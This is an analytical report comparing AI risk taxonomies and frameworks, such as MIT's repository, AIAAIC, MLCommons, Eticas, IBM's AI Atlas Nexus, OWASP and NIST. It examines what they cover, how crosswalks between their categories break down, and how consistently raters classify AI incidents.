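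The MIT team based its domain taxonomy on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which was among the most cited in the review. The entries that most often didn't fit that taxonomy's six areas concerned failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and reckless competition or weak governance, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. The causal taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of pathways to dangerous AI, which are sorted by when a system became dangerous and what made it so. The team revised this list three times to arrive at its questions about entity, intent and timing.

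The team could not code 13% of the entries under the domain taxonomy or 14% under the causal one. Some were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Others weren't risks, such as the heading "Governance - Regulation", which had no explanation of how regulation was a danger.

### What the frameworks leave out

Two of the 74 documents (3%) mention AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems have interests that people could harm. About five (7%) mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or by setting off a chain of failures. Most entries (62%) concern risks that arise after a system is deployed, and only 13% concern risks that arise before.

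More than three-quarters of the documents mention something in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes AI welfare and multi-agent risks. A document can count as covering this domain without mentioning either of those risks. Comparing the same documents on MIT's seven domains would therefore show much more agreement than comparing them on the 24 subdomains.

The average of eight also doesn't measure how much any two frameworks overlap. Two frameworks that each cover eight subdomains could share all eight or none. If each framework's eight were random, the two would share between two and three on average. Real frameworks probably share more, because some subdomains are much more popular than others.

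The average of eight subdomains per framework is probably a little low because of the coding rules. Many risks belong in more than one subdomain, but the team put each entry only in the most relevant one. For example, AI-generated disinformation could count as misinformation or as malicious use. A framework that lists it once is counted as covering one subdomain, although it arguably covers two.

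There could also be mistakes, since one person extracted each entry and one person coded it, though difficult cases were discussed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do each job would have reduced the risk of bias or error, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way. I expect such errors to barely change the average across 74 documents, but they could easily change the figure for AI welfare, where adding one overlooked entry would raise the count from two documents to three.

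### The same question on other lists

Four other studies compare schemes. Abercrombie and colleagues compared eight taxonomies with AIAAIC's harm types. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) checks 17 other schemes, many of them commercial filters for harmful text, for the seven hazards tested in an early version of what became AILuminate. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) compares ten classifications with its own list of workplace risks from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit posts and checks it against MIT's.

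| List used as the yardstick | What the team compared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's 24 subdomains | 74 general frameworks | 8 covered on average (range 1 to 20) |
| AIAAIC's 9 harm types | 8 taxonomies | 5.75 covered on average (range 3 to 8) |
| MLCommons' 7 tested hazards | 17 schemes | 5 schemes cover all seven; the narrowest covers two |
| 15 categories of workplace-agent risk | 10 classifications | 2 categories have no full match anywhere |
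| MIT's 24 subdomains | 1 taxonomy built from Reddit posts | 13 covered, 8 partly covered, 3 not covered |

The average taxonomy covers a third of MIT's 24 narrow categories but nearly two-thirds of AIAAIC's nine broad ones. The gap may partly be because the two teams examined different sets of taxonomies, but broad categories are also much easier to cover than narrow ones. AIAAIC's taxonomy is the only one in its table that covers all nine categories, but those categories are its own, and any taxonomy would get full coverage in a table built from its own categories.

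A tick can also reflect a very loose match. In MLCommons' comparison, five of the 17 schemes have an entry for every hazard (the accompanying text says four, but its counts add up to only 16 schemes). Vidgen and colleagues accepted very broad categories as matches. SafetyBench, a set of test questions for language models, has a category called "Illegal Activities" that counts as covering five of the seven hazards, including child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. "Toxicity" in the Perspective API, a filter for abusive online comments, counts as covering nonviolent crimes, though such a filter could easily miss a polite request for help with a scam. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matches are imperfect and that broad categories make test results hard to interpret.

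Conversely, nearly all of the 17 schemes have categories with no counterpart among MLCommons' seven, such as profanity and misinformation. Some of these gaps arise because the comparison uses only those seven categories. Sexual content, for example, is missing from the seven but was among the 13 hazards in MLCommons' full taxonomy, although there were no tests for it yet.

### Gaps that depend on the source material

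The workplace comparison uses a more careful scale of full, partial and no match. Nine of the ten classifications fully cover discrimination, but none fully covers strategic failures or operational failures such as disrupted workflows. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that existing schemes were not designed for the risks that agents bring to a workplace.

Other taxonomies may well be missing operational failures, but La Malfa and colleagues' list partly reflects how they made it. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and had it write 8,356 short scenarios in which an agent causes trouble. They then added 233 real incidents and failures and extended an existing taxonomy until every scenario and incident had a category. A model prompted with job tasks will naturally write much more about disrupted work than about society at large, and only 0.4% of the scenarios fell under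 risks to the functioning of society. La Malfa and colleagues attribute this low share to their method. The method could equally explain why operational failures, at 8.9%, were common enough to seem like a serious omission from other lists.

They also ran a small experiment that complicates the idea of a gap. Twenty-six workers classified 130 workplace risk scenarios using three taxonomies, including MIT's, with "no good fit" as an option. The workers found a fitting category 96% to 98% of the time with each taxonomy. But 52% of their answers under MIT's taxonomy fell in one domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations. One of them, a family doctor, complained that for a wrongly prescribed drug, MIT's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure rather than the danger to patients. A taxonomy like this has a category for the risk, but a hospital that used it to count incidents would learn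 little about what happened to the people involved.

Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from what ordinary users wrote on Reddit. They filtered 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 down to 575,000 about harm from AI, then had a language model extract the topics and organise them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Two researchers compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains and agreed on 21 of them before discussing their differences (kappa = 0.79).

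The three subdomains marked as missing are power centralisation, environmental harm and AI welfare. Reddit users did write about these topics, but too rarely for any to get its own category. The filter probably contributed too, because it accepted posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed anxiety or other distress. A calm post about whether chatbots might one day suffer would not have qualified.

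Some of the partial matches are loose. MIT's "governance failure" covers laws and oversight that lag behind AI, but its partial match on the Reddit side covers platforms that wrongly ban accounts and offer no human to appeal to. This looks like a jingle fallacy, since the two categories share the word "governance" but describe different risks. MIT's "competitive dynamics" covers developers racing one another, but its partial match is a category about exaggerated marketing. A stricter coder could reasonably have marked both MIT categories as missing.

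Rowe and colleagues also list harms that they say MIT's taxonomy lacks. One is unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay. But their own mapping places this harm under two MIT subdomains, unequal performance across groups and declining employment quality. MIT's taxonomy covers the harm without naming it, so the difference is in granularity rather than coverage. Grief over an AI companion that a company has withdrawn or changed is a better candidate for a gap in coverage, because it doesn't appear anywhere in the mapping.

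### Shared ancestry

When many taxonomies list the same risk, experts often did not identify it independently. Six of MIT's seven domains closely follow the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, so agreement between the two is almost no evidence that experts reached the same conclusions independently. The 74 documents in the MIT review also include several related papers by Weidinger and colleagues, and a category that all of them share is counted once for each paper. Frameworks that resemble Weidinger's will also tend to score well on MIT's list, because that list was developed from Weidinger's taxonomy.

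The other schemes also draw on earlier work. La Malfa and colleagues extended an earlier taxonomy of generative AI risks and took seven of their ten comparison schemes from Abercrombie and colleagues' table. The AIAAIC team assessed existing taxonomies before writing their own, and MLCommons' team reviewed more than 25. Borrowing is sensible, since renaming a known risk such as fraud helps nobody, but it means that the taxonomies can't all be counted as independent sources.

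The Reddit taxonomy is the closest thing here to an independent check, because Rowe and colleagues gave the language model no existing taxonomy. The resulting categories still cover 13 of MIT's subdomains, including discrimination, privacy and fraud. I find this more persuasive than agreement between related taxonomies. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the codes applied to the posts drew partly on the categories of the AI Incident Database and the OECD, and the language model's training data presumably included older taxonomies.

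Another check could be whether separate research communities worry about the same things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from it. The ethics papers concentrate on injustice and harms that are already happening, while the safety papers are mostly about anticipating risks from future AI capabilities. A taxonomy based on only one of these literatures will miss the risks that literature leaves out.

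However, both groups write about poor transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and inadequate governance. They rarely discuss each other's work, so copying is a less likely explanation for this overlap. But one author assigned the risk categories from titles and abstracts alone, so the overlap shows that the groups share an interest in these topics, though they may define them differently.

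### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing taxonomies with what has actually gone wrong. It uses three sources: developers' descriptions of their models, called model cards, from the sharing site Hugging Face; an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 risks from 43 frameworks; and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from news reports.

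The model cards contained less than their number suggests. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of these the developer had simply left the default template in place. The rest yielded 37,401 mentions of risks, but only 2,863 distinct ones, because developers copy from one another's cards. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates when they compared the three sources on MIT's domains:

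| MIT domain | Model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks developers mention fall in the two remaining domains. Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of mentions and 27% of incidents, while failures of the AI system itself make up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents, and this category includes the cloned-voice call of 2019.

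I think this conclusion is much stronger for developers than for researchers. An incident database lists individual events, whereas a framework lists kinds of risk. If fraud is one of 20 entries in a framework, it makes up 5% of the list, but it is still covered. Even researchers who foresaw every incident would produce percentages different from those in the news, because they would have no reason to list fraud again for every victim.

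Differences in labelling could also explain part of the gap. The MIT team labelled the researchers' risks by hand, but a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT risks, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. When it disagreed, it most often put the risk under malicious use (32 risks) or misinformation (26), the same two domains in which researchers supposedly have blind spots. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these answers were defensible, because the risks fit more than one domain. But if GPT-4o also put incidents in these two domains more often than human labellers would have, some of the gap between 17% and 22% comes from the change of labeller.

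The developers' figure of 4% doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o labelled both the model cards and the incidents. Small labelling errors also can't explain the gap between 4% and 22%. Part of the gap may still be legitimate, because a model card describes one model, and the developer of a speech transcription model has little reason to warn about deepfakes.

News coverage is also a biased measure of risk, because it favors sudden events over gradual change. A stolen payment can make the news within days, while the slow loss of a profession's skills may never produce a single event to report. Rao and colleagues accept this, and describe researchers' greater attention to social and economic harm as forward-looking rather than misplaced.

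They also repeated the classification with DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for failures of the AI system itself. Many of the technical failures that developers had reported therefore fell under "representation and toxicity", whose share rose to more than 62%, compared with 44% for the nearest domain in MIT's taxonomy. A reader who saw only the DeepMind version would conclude from the same model cards that developers worry mostly about bias and offensive content.

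### When a missing risk is an oversight

Some taxonomies rightly omit risks outside their scope. One taxonomy in AIAAIC's table, by researchers at Sony, covers only AI that generates speech. It has ticks for autonomy, reputation and financial harm, which all matter in voice cloning, but none for environmental harm. Adding a category for data centres' electricity use would improve its score but would probably not help anyone securing a speech generator. Similarly, Microsoft's Azure content filter screens text for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and covers only three of MLCommons' seven hazards. It would be a mistake to read its list as Microsoft's view of everything that can go wrong with AI.

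An omission is more worrying if it appears on several lists of gaps and isn't justified by the taxonomies' purposes. AI welfare is hard to judge by this standard. Few of the taxonomies in the MIT review include it, but AIAAIC's table could not show its absence because none of the table's nine harm types covers harm to an AI system.

Coverage of environmental harm is easier to check, and it is patchy almost everywhere. Only three of the eight taxonomies in AIAAIC's table include environmental harm. It has no category in the Reddit taxonomy, and it makes up 3% of researchers' entries and at most 0.3% of developers' mentions in Rao and colleagues' data. The lack of attention is understandable for Reddit users, who don't see the power station behind a chatbot, but less so for developers, who choose how much computing to use. If the AIAAIC team read TASRA correctly, its omission of environmental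 harm is the hardest in the table to justify, because it is a taxonomy of *societal-scale* risks.

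## Can the categories of one taxonomy be translated into another?

Translating a category into a broader one of the same kind is usually safe, but translating between different kinds, such as an attack and the damage it does, often fails. Published crosswalks, the tables that link one taxonomy's categories to another's, contain many such mismatches, often under labels that hide them.

According to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), practitioners need a crosswalk when they want to adopt a new taxonomy but have already labelled everything under an old one.

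### What a link claims

To build a crosswalk, someone reads the definition of each category in one taxonomy, looks for counterparts in the other, and records what kind of counterpart each one is. IBM and Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, both use link types from SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for publishing vocabularies. An early mapping table from Eticas connects the company's categories to 14 outside frameworks with 154 links:

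| Link type | What it claims about the outside category | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | It means the same thing | 13 |
| Close match | It is similar enough to substitute for some purposes | 110 |
| Broad match | It is wider and contains the Eticas category | 15 |
| Narrow match | It is part of the Eticas category | 8 |
| Related match | It is connected in some other way | 8 |

"Close" accounts for 71% of the links and is vague, because it doesn't show which category is wider or what each one leaves out. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) instead uses terms such as "subset of" and "intersects with", and adds a number for the strength of each link. Readers can at least tell from "intersects with" that each side contains something the other lacks. Eticas leaves the link types out of its public web pages, so visitors can't tell an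 exact match from a loose one.

A good crosswalk also shows which categories have no counterpart. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, checked Eticas's current taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in a generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency. They found direct counterparts for seven areas and partial ones for four. They left intellectual property as a gap because they considered a named gap more useful than a weak match.

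### Why close links don't chain

Suppose every category contains ten incidents, and a close link joins two categories that share eight. The first category contains incidents 1 to 10, the second 3 to 12, and the third 5 to 14, so the first and third share only six. If the pattern continues, the fifth link leads to a category with incidents 11 to 20, which shares none with the first. For this reason, SKOS lets software chain exact links but not close ones.

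The rule matters for any crosswalk that connects frameworks through a hub. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their Eticas taxonomy a Rosetta Stone for 18 frameworks. Translating from one outside framework to another takes two links, one into an Eticas category and one out of it. The early mapping table contains 570 such routes, only 11 of which consist of two exact links.

Even those 11 aren't all reliable. Eticas marks its environmental category as an exact match for both MIT's "Environmental harm" and an OECD principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and environmental sustainability. Software that follows the SKOS rules would infer that the MIT category and the OECD principle mean the same thing, although inclusive growth covers much more than the environment.

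The table also contains a contradiction. It marks NIST's category "Harmful Bias & Homogenization" as wider than Eticas's "Outcome disparities" but narrower than Eticas's "Representational harm". Taken literally, this makes every outcome disparity a representational harm, yet Eticas defines the two as separate groups. The file lists NIST's category under several names, one of which ends in "(representational dimension)". Whoever linked the category to "Representational harm" probably had only that part of it in mind, but all the names share one identifier, so software applies the link to the whole category.

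### Privacy leakage in three schemes

One chain in the table starts with MIT's subdomain 2.1, "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". Eticas marks this as close to its own "Model-level privacy", which covers models that expose private information through their outputs or structure. Eticas also marks "Model-level privacy" as close to "Membership Inference Attack" in the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data.

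Three invented cases show what happens along the way. The placements follow from the categories' names and definitions.

| Case | MIT 2.1 | Eticas: model-level privacy | Data Privacy Vocabulary: membership inference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system obtains people's medical details without permission | Yes | No, it belongs under data collection and use | No |
| A chatbot recites a phone number from its training data | Yes | Yes | No |
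| An attacker discovers that a patient's record was used to train a hospital's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each step in the chain leads to a more specific category that leaves out a case the previous one covered. A security team can use the last label to identify which attack to defend against, but a regulator who used this chain to convert a file of privacy incidents would mislabel most of them. Converting in the opposite direction keeps every label correct and loses only detail. Conditional entropy measures this one-way loss. Both links should arguably have been narrow matches, which can be chained because a part of a part is still a part of the whole.

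Galdon Clavell and colleagues look for equivalents of a more specific category, the leakage of personal data, in seven frameworks. They mark it as an exact match for both MIT's privacy subdomain and IBM's "revealing personal information in output". But a system that correctly guesses someone's illness from their shopping and never reveals the guess fits MIT's subdomain and not IBM's category, so at least one of these matches isn't exact.

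Links also go out of date. In version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy, Eticas widened this category to include companies' confidential information, renamed it, and redirected the old identifier to the new one. Old records are still correct under the wider label, but an exact link to a category that covers only personal data is no longer exact. The number of incidents in the category could also rise just because its definition changed.

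### Risks, mechanisms and causes

The step from "Model-level privacy" to "Membership Inference Attack" also went from a risk to a method of attack. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most taxonomies mix such different kinds of items. Their example is a catalogue that lists "discriminatory outcomes", which is a harm, beside "dataset bias", which they call a mechanism, and "lack of team diversity", which is a root cause. A crosswalk between two such lists can easily link a harm in one to a cause in the other, which are connected but are not translations of each other.

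They solve this by making each category a risk and listing under it the *mechanisms* by which the risk appears. Leakage of sensitive information has four mechanisms, including disclosure, in which a model reveals information that someone entered earlier in the conversation, and memorisation, in which it reveals information from its training data.

The difference affects how Eticas grades a system. In published test results for an early version of GPT-4, the model disclosed email addresses from the conversation in 0% of trials with no examples of such a disclosure, 51% with one example, and 84% with three. Eticas rates 51% as severity 4 out of 5. If the model had leaked *memorised* addresses at the same rate, the rating would have been 5, because the top band begins at 30% for memorisation and at 60% for disclosure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the stricter threshold by saying that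 people who typed in the data have some idea that they exposed it, while people whose data was in the training set have none. A crosswalk that transfers only the label "privacy leakage" loses the distinction between memorisation and disclosure.

The distinction is useful, but Eticas doesn't apply it consistently. It calls dataset bias a mechanism and unrepresentative training data a cause, although unrepresentative data is one of the main forms of dataset bias. It lists poor governance as a top-level risk, but also describes it as the reason that many systems discriminate. It says that it avoids equating a harm with an activity, yet it marks leakage of personal data as an exact match for "Prevent PII leakage", a control in a standard for AI agents. Outsiders can't check most of the mechanisms, because Eticas, which sells audits, publishes them only for a few worked examples.

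Taxonomies differ on what they count as a risk rather than a mechanism. The 21 risks in OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* include "Cross-Context & Multi-User Conversation Bleed", in which one user's data appears in another's session. Eticas treats much the same thing as a mechanism of leakage. Someone linking the two lists must therefore decide whether a risk can match a mechanism.

Software can prevent some of these mismatches. The *Framework mappings style guide* of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, specifies which kinds of entry can be linked to each framework. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what organisations should do and doesn't list threats, so CoSAI's software rejects any link from a risk to that framework. This check would not catch a mistaken link between two entries that are both labelled as risks.

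### AIRO and VAIR

Another approach is to record each part of an event separately. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a machine-readable model with 56 classes. It has separate slots for the source of a risk, the risk itself, its direct consequence, the impact on people, society or the environment, and any control.

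One test case for AIRO is Uber's facial recognition check, which failed to recognise some drivers, particularly from ethnic minorities, who then lost their contracts. A taxonomy that allows only one label per case would force a coder to choose between bias, technical failure and job loss. With AIRO, the coder could enter the system's poor accuracy as the source, the dismissal as the consequence and the lost income as the impact. People who sort cases by cause could then use the same record as people who sort them by harm.

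The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies 402 classes to fill the slots. They include 118 purposes for using AI and 44 risk sources, but only four consequences and five impacts. VAIR is therefore much better at describing AI systems than at describing the damage they do, and could not replace a list like AIAAIC's 69 specific harms.

Golpayegani and colleagues tried the two vocabularies on one invented case and two real ones, and used software to check them for structural errors. The community group behind the Data Privacy Vocabulary has since adopted material from both. Golpayegani and colleagues also analysed 63 works that cite AIRO and found that 22 of them reuse it. This shows that people find AIRO useful, but nobody has measured whether different people would fill in the slots the same way. Consequence and impact look especially easy to confuse, since a driver's dismissal could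 arguably be either.

### From a risk to a mitigation in AI Atlas Nexus

IBM reused AIRO in AI Atlas Nexus, a free tool formerly called Risk Atlas Nexus. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* lists eight sources of risks:

- IBM's own AI Risk Atlas;
- IBM's Granite Guardian, a set of detectors for harmful text;
- the MIT AI Risk Repository;
- NIST's generative AI profile;
- AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies;
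- AILuminate;
- the Unified Control Framework from the company Credo;
- the OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications.

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes three ways for contributors to propose links between these taxonomies. They can write the links by hand, have software find risks with similar embeddings, or ask a language model whether two risks might be related. Each link goes into a file with its type and the method used to propose it. IBM calls the automatic methods experimental and says human verification is essential. But the instructions don't require a second reviewer, and neither Bagehorn and colleagues nor a later paper on the tool reports how many proposed links reviewers reject.

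Two sample links in IBM's instructions connect AILuminate's "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same IBM category, "Harmful output". If a chatbot had helped write the script for the 2019 cloned-voice call, its reply would be relabelled from "Nonviolent Crimes" to "Harmful output". Nobody could tell from the new label whether the chatbot had helped with a fraud or an assault.

The later paper, *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026), describes how someone would use the finished links. The user describes a planned system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and chooses a taxonomy. A language model picks out the risks that seem to apply, and the user reviews them. One might be "Confabulation", NIST's term for AI stating falsehoods with confidence. Selecting it brings up NIST's definition, linked risks from other taxonomies, controls that might help,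 and tests that measure the problem.

A hospital that had chosen IBM's taxonomy would see "Hallucination" instead. IBM links this category to NIST's "Confabulation", so the hospital can find the actions NIST recommends without reclassifying anything.

IBM also links hallucination to OWASP's "Overreliance", which means trusting a model's output too much. The link is useful for finding mitigations, because doctors who check the chatbot's answers will catch some of its errors. But it is not a translation, because checking doesn't make the chatbot hallucinate less. A further link to MIT's "Overreliance and unsafe use" would also look reasonable, but that subdomain includes emotional dependence on AI, whose remedies won't prevent a wrong diagnosis.

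Vejsbjerg and colleagues report positive informal feedback and more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration. They report no test of whether the links are correct or whether they lead users to better mitigations.

### The OWASP and NIST crosswalks

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) on September 1. The crosswalk links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It works more like an index than a translation. In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, project leader Guilherme Junior explains that each file in an earlier version shows which controls in a given framework address a given vulnerability.

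Companies can tick the frameworks they follow and see which vulnerabilities remain uncovered. But a link means only that someone judged a control relevant, not that the control works or that the company has applied it properly. In the earlier version, an automatic check covers each file's sections, links and counts, so the judgement of relevance depends on human reviewers. Users can also upload security test results, which are much better evidence than a tick.

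NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks, which are tables that link its AI Risk Management Framework to other documents. Outside organisations such as Microsoft and Japan's AI Safety Institute submitted many of these tables. NIST staff check that the other document is free to use, that the crosswalk describes NIST's framework accurately, and that it isn't an advertisement. They don't promise to check whether it describes the other document accurately. NIST also warns that a listing is not an endorsement and doesn't mean that either document fully covers the other.

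Some of these crosswalks have no link types. For example, NIST's list includes one for ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. It puts the function "Govern" next to a list of clauses on leadership, responsibilities and resources, without specifying how they correspond. Readers can use it to find the relevant pages, but it isn't enough to convert records from one framework to the other.

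### Would two teams draw the same links?

Nobody seems to have had two teams independently build the same AI risk crosswalk and compared the results. Rowe and colleagues came closest, with a double-checked comparison of the Reddit taxonomy and MIT's. But both researchers were on the same team, and they judged whether each subdomain was covered, which is easier than choosing a link type. NIST lists two crosswalks for ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023 and 2025, but the second is a revision of the first. *Metadata mappings* calls CoSAI's own links a "best-effort initial population".

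The existing tables allow a small comparison. IBM links its "Hallucination" to NIST's "Confabulation". Eticas places "Confabulation" close to the same category as IBM's "Output → Robustness", the group that contains hallucination. The two crosswalks therefore agree, but this is an easy case because the two words are near-synonyms. The crosswalks also may not be fully independent, since IBM has added the Eticas taxonomy to its tool.

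A proper test would give two teams the same definitions and have them link categories independently. The raw percentage of agreement would be almost useless, because most pairs of categories are unrelated. MIT's 24 subdomains and Eticas's 70 subcategories make 1,680 pairs. If each team linked 60 pairs and only 30 were the same, the teams would agree on 96% of all pairs but on only a third of the 90 pairs that at least one team linked. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.48. The teams would also have to compare link types, since one team could label a link "exact" and the other label it "narrow".

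## Do different people put the same incident in the same category?

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that no formal study has tested whether independent users can apply MIT's two taxonomies consistently. Several teams have run small tests of these and similar schemes, usually with raters who helped write the scheme. Agreement ranged from barely above chance to almost perfect. On the whole, people agree fairly well about what kind of harm an incident caused and much less about how serious it was.

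### MIT's pilot

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot test of its Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports of 10 incidents, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains plus an extra one from each of the three most common domains. They classified each incident under five schemes: harm severity, the EU AI Act's risk tiers, and MIT's causal taxonomy, domains and subdomains. They followed the same instructions as the model and had to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere.

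The team calculated weighted kappa for the two schemes with ordered categories and got 0.56 for the AI Act tier and 0.31 for severity. The tier figure comes from only 10 ratings, while the severity figure comes from 100 because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident. The team counted exact matches for the other three schemes. Each incident has one domain and one subdomain, so changing one label moves the domain or subdomain score by 10 percentage points. The team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

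The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. The team compared eight language models' labels with the consensus, using the reviewers' agreement before the discussion as the human baseline. All eight models comfortably beat the baseline on the causal taxonomy. Most were close to it on domains, and those that fell short on subdomains missed it by about one incident. They did much worse on AI Act tiers, where four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance.

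To fix this, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasons for their tier ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every scheme. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so they could have raised the scores without helping on any other incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and intends to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker as it changes.

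### Other tests of agreement

Most other teams measured agreement to check their own coding before using the labels for something else. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children by the type of harm and the failure behind it, and calculated agreement on a random 150. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news coverage, classified 1,060 short summaries of AI's negative impacts.

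Some teams had narrower aims. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wanted to count specific kinds of incident, so their raters judged whether database entries matched a description, such as injuries involving self-driving cars. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tried out a scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems.

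Two teams rated text from chatbots. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) looked for harm to people with disabilities, and in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people relied too heavily on AI companions.

| Study | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds | 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 for severity, 0.56 for AI Act tier |
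| Abercrombie and colleagues (AIAAIC) | The working group that wrote the scheme | 39 incidents, with over 1,000 annotations | The group used disagreements to revise the scheme |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Three authors of the scheme | 5 security incidents | Jaccard index 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two members of the team that wrote the scheme | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 for harm, 0.67 for failure; kappa 0.58 for flagging a plausible worst case |
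| Mengesha and colleagues | Panels of three and four | Two samples of incidents | Mean kappa 0.56 for self-driving cars, 0.68 for chatbots |
| Allaham and colleagues | Two authors, who extended an existing scheme | 1,060 summaries | Alpha 0.97 |
| Kim and colleagues | Four people with experience of disability | 175 prompts and 525 replies | Alpha 0.86 for type of disability, 0.43 to 0.56 for severity; mean kappa 0.31 for harmful or safe |
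| Nguyen and colleagues | Three to five authors per transcript | 114 transcripts | Median alpha 0.76 across 36 codes |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The Jaccard index is the number of labels two coders share, divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If each coder applies ten labels and eight are the same, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. The index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so Bieringer and colleagues' 0.65 to 0.78 would probably be lower as a kappa.

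The number of AIAAIC annotations is also a poor measure of how many incidents were coded or how many people coded them. In the version of the data that *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes, each annotation records one coder linking one type of harm to one group of people, so a thorough coder could produce many annotations of a single incident.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their median alpha. If two coders agree on 76.5% of their yes-or-no decisions, alpha can't exceed about 0.53. Perhaps they measured raw agreement by a stricter standard, such as requiring all three to five coders to agree.

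Jiao and colleagues explain that, by Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. In the table, only the alphas for the news study and for type of disability are above 0.80. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

### Raters who wrote the scheme

The agreement score of 0.97 in the news study is weak evidence of how well newcomers would agree. The two authors started with 16 categories from AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies. They set aside every summary that didn't fit and used those summaries to build 16 new categories, revising the definitions as they went. They coded independently, but people who write definitions together also learn how the other person interprets borderline cases. Their material was also unusually simple,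 because GPT-4o had already split each article into statements that described one impact each.

Allaham and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the finished definitions and asked it to classify the same summaries. They scored the results on 12 broader categories, which should have made the task easier. GPT-4o's macro F1 was only 0.60. (F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the model finds with the share of its labels that are right. Macro F1 is the average over all categories, and 1 is perfect.)

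Yet GPT-4o put only 14.6% of the summaries in a category that was wrong and irrelevant. When its label differed from the authors', it was usually still plausible. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of its choices may have been worse than the authors'. But if several categories often fitted a summary and the authors nearly always agreed on which one to use, they were probably relying partly on shared habits that aren't in their written definitions.

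Practice and discussion can raise agreement considerably. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators rated each social media post, and their first agreement score for how much harm the posts could cause was 0.25. After the team merged overlapping categories, such as race, ethnicity and nationality, and clarified its guidelines, the score rose to 0.53. The team then chose to publish each annotator's ratings separately rather than try to raise agreement further.

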